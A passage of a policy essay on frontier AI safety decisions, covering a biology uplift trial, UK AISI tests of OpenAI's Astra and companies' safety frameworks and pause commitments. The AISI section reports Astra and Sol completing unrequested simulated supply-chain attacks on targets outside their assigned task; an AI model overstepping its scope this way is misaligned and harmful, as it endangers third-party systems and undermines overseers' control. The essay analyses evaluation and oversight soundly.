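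The results for individual tasks point slightly the other way. People with AI did better on four of the five. For example, 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

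The trial does not prove the companies right either. They had to decide whether a model could "meaningfully" or "significantly" help a novice, and the trial did not show that it could. It shows most clearly that the written tests the companies used are a weak guide to the danger, because AI models that do very well on written biology questions did not make beginners much more successful at the whole procedure. That is a good reason to run more trials like this one before release.

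A larger trial would still not settle whether the caution was right, because neither company has said how large an increase counts as meaningful. These results are fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of a tenfold increase, but they don't establish whether the models fell short of a 1.4-fold increase. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models.

Caution can be the right decision even if the model turns out to be harmless, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. The companies' decisions should be judged by what they knew in 2025 and what the safeguards cost. They suspected a danger but had no laboratory results, and a filter was fairly cheap, so adding one was reasonable. Withholding the models for a year on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

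### The British tests of Astra

Later evidence about Astra points in the opposite direction. On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for a pre-release version. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which a hacker tampers with software that the real target relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assigned task. Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The attacks were simulated, so no real system was at risk.

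These results suggest that OpenAI's August pause was not a false alarm. They fit the Critical rating and support the limits on access and the monitoring.

AISI's results cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. OpenAI ran its own tests with tempting targets, modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. In AISI's tests, however, Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

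The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks. Suppose Sol attempts an attack in 60 percent of runs and succeeds in about a tenth of them, while Astra attempts one in only 35 percent but nearly always succeeds. The completion rates would then be close to AISI's, even though Astra misbehaves less often. But a victim cares about completed attacks, so better behaviour would not make Astra safer in this example. The test environments also differed, and a model that behaves well in one may not in another.

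AISI tested Astra without the classifiers, so the public safeguards might have stopped these attacks. The results still show why OpenAI needs the classifiers. A zero in a company's own test is poor evidence that a model would behave safely if the classifiers failed.

### Thresholds and signatures

The companies made the 2025 decisions under policies that define danger in similar words but differ in when they require protection. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a comparable policy called the Frontier Safety Framework.

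| Policy in 2025 | Threshold in biology | When protection is due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Significant help to people with basic scientific training | Unless the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Meaningful help to a novice in causing severe harm | Before release at High; also during development at Critical | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group |
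| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Significant help to people with few resources in causing mass casualties | Early-warning tests should give notice before the model gets there | An internal governance body, which reviews a safety case |

Anthropic's policy reversed the burden of proof by requiring the company to take precautions unless it could rule a danger out. OpenAI reached the same result by choosing to be cautious in individual cases, which leaves it freer to choose differently next time. Google's early-warning tests provide a safety margin if testers repeat them often enough.

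Words such as "significant" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever approves the release, and at all three companies that person or body is part of the company. Boards can oversee the decision, but their members also have a duty to the business. Outsiders may not even be able to check whether a company has kept its promises. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the agent launch, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls that High requires. It adds that the standard is so vague that no outsider could disprove a claim to have met it.

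Anthropic has since opened its process somewhat. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". They can notice a weak test before a release, which is better than reading about it afterwards. But Amodei's announcement, as Johnson reports it, doesn't give them a veto. The EU's code requires signatories to justify their decisions to officials, but it also leaves those decisions to the company.

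### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that sets its own safety standard can also change it. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

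Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also said that it was unsure, given the state of the science of testing, whether some models had crossed its thresholds, and that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone.

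The argument that withholding a model prevents nothing if a competitor's model could do the same damage has some force, but every other developer can make it too. Suppose criminals could do the same damage with either of two companies' models. The companies could prevent all of it if both withheld their models, but withholding only one would prevent none of it. Each company can therefore justify releasing its own, and neither holds back.

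Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed promise to pause creates such a moment, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The new condition also requires Anthropic to judge its own lead, which is hard to measure and easy to underestimate when a pause would be expensive. Published risk reports let outsiders criticise that judgement, but they don't oblige the company to act on the criticism.

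OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, although OpenAI again decides whether it has met them.

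Some pauses have happened even under competitive pressure. Bau (2026), a computer scientist, praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos despite the company's growing revenue and fierce rivalry with OpenAI, but warned that Wall Street and the national security establishment would press it to resume quickly. In November, Anthropic held back models again, although its policy no longer promised to do so.

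Anthropic also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Johnson connects the six-week delay with the model's release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats it as a separate decision about training. According to Scripps News, Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

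Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had also slowed down that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting.

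KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, rather than relying on voluntary restraint. He also suggested that Congress could let a federal body decide when developers must pause training. A pause that binds every American developer would remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival, though not to a foreign one.
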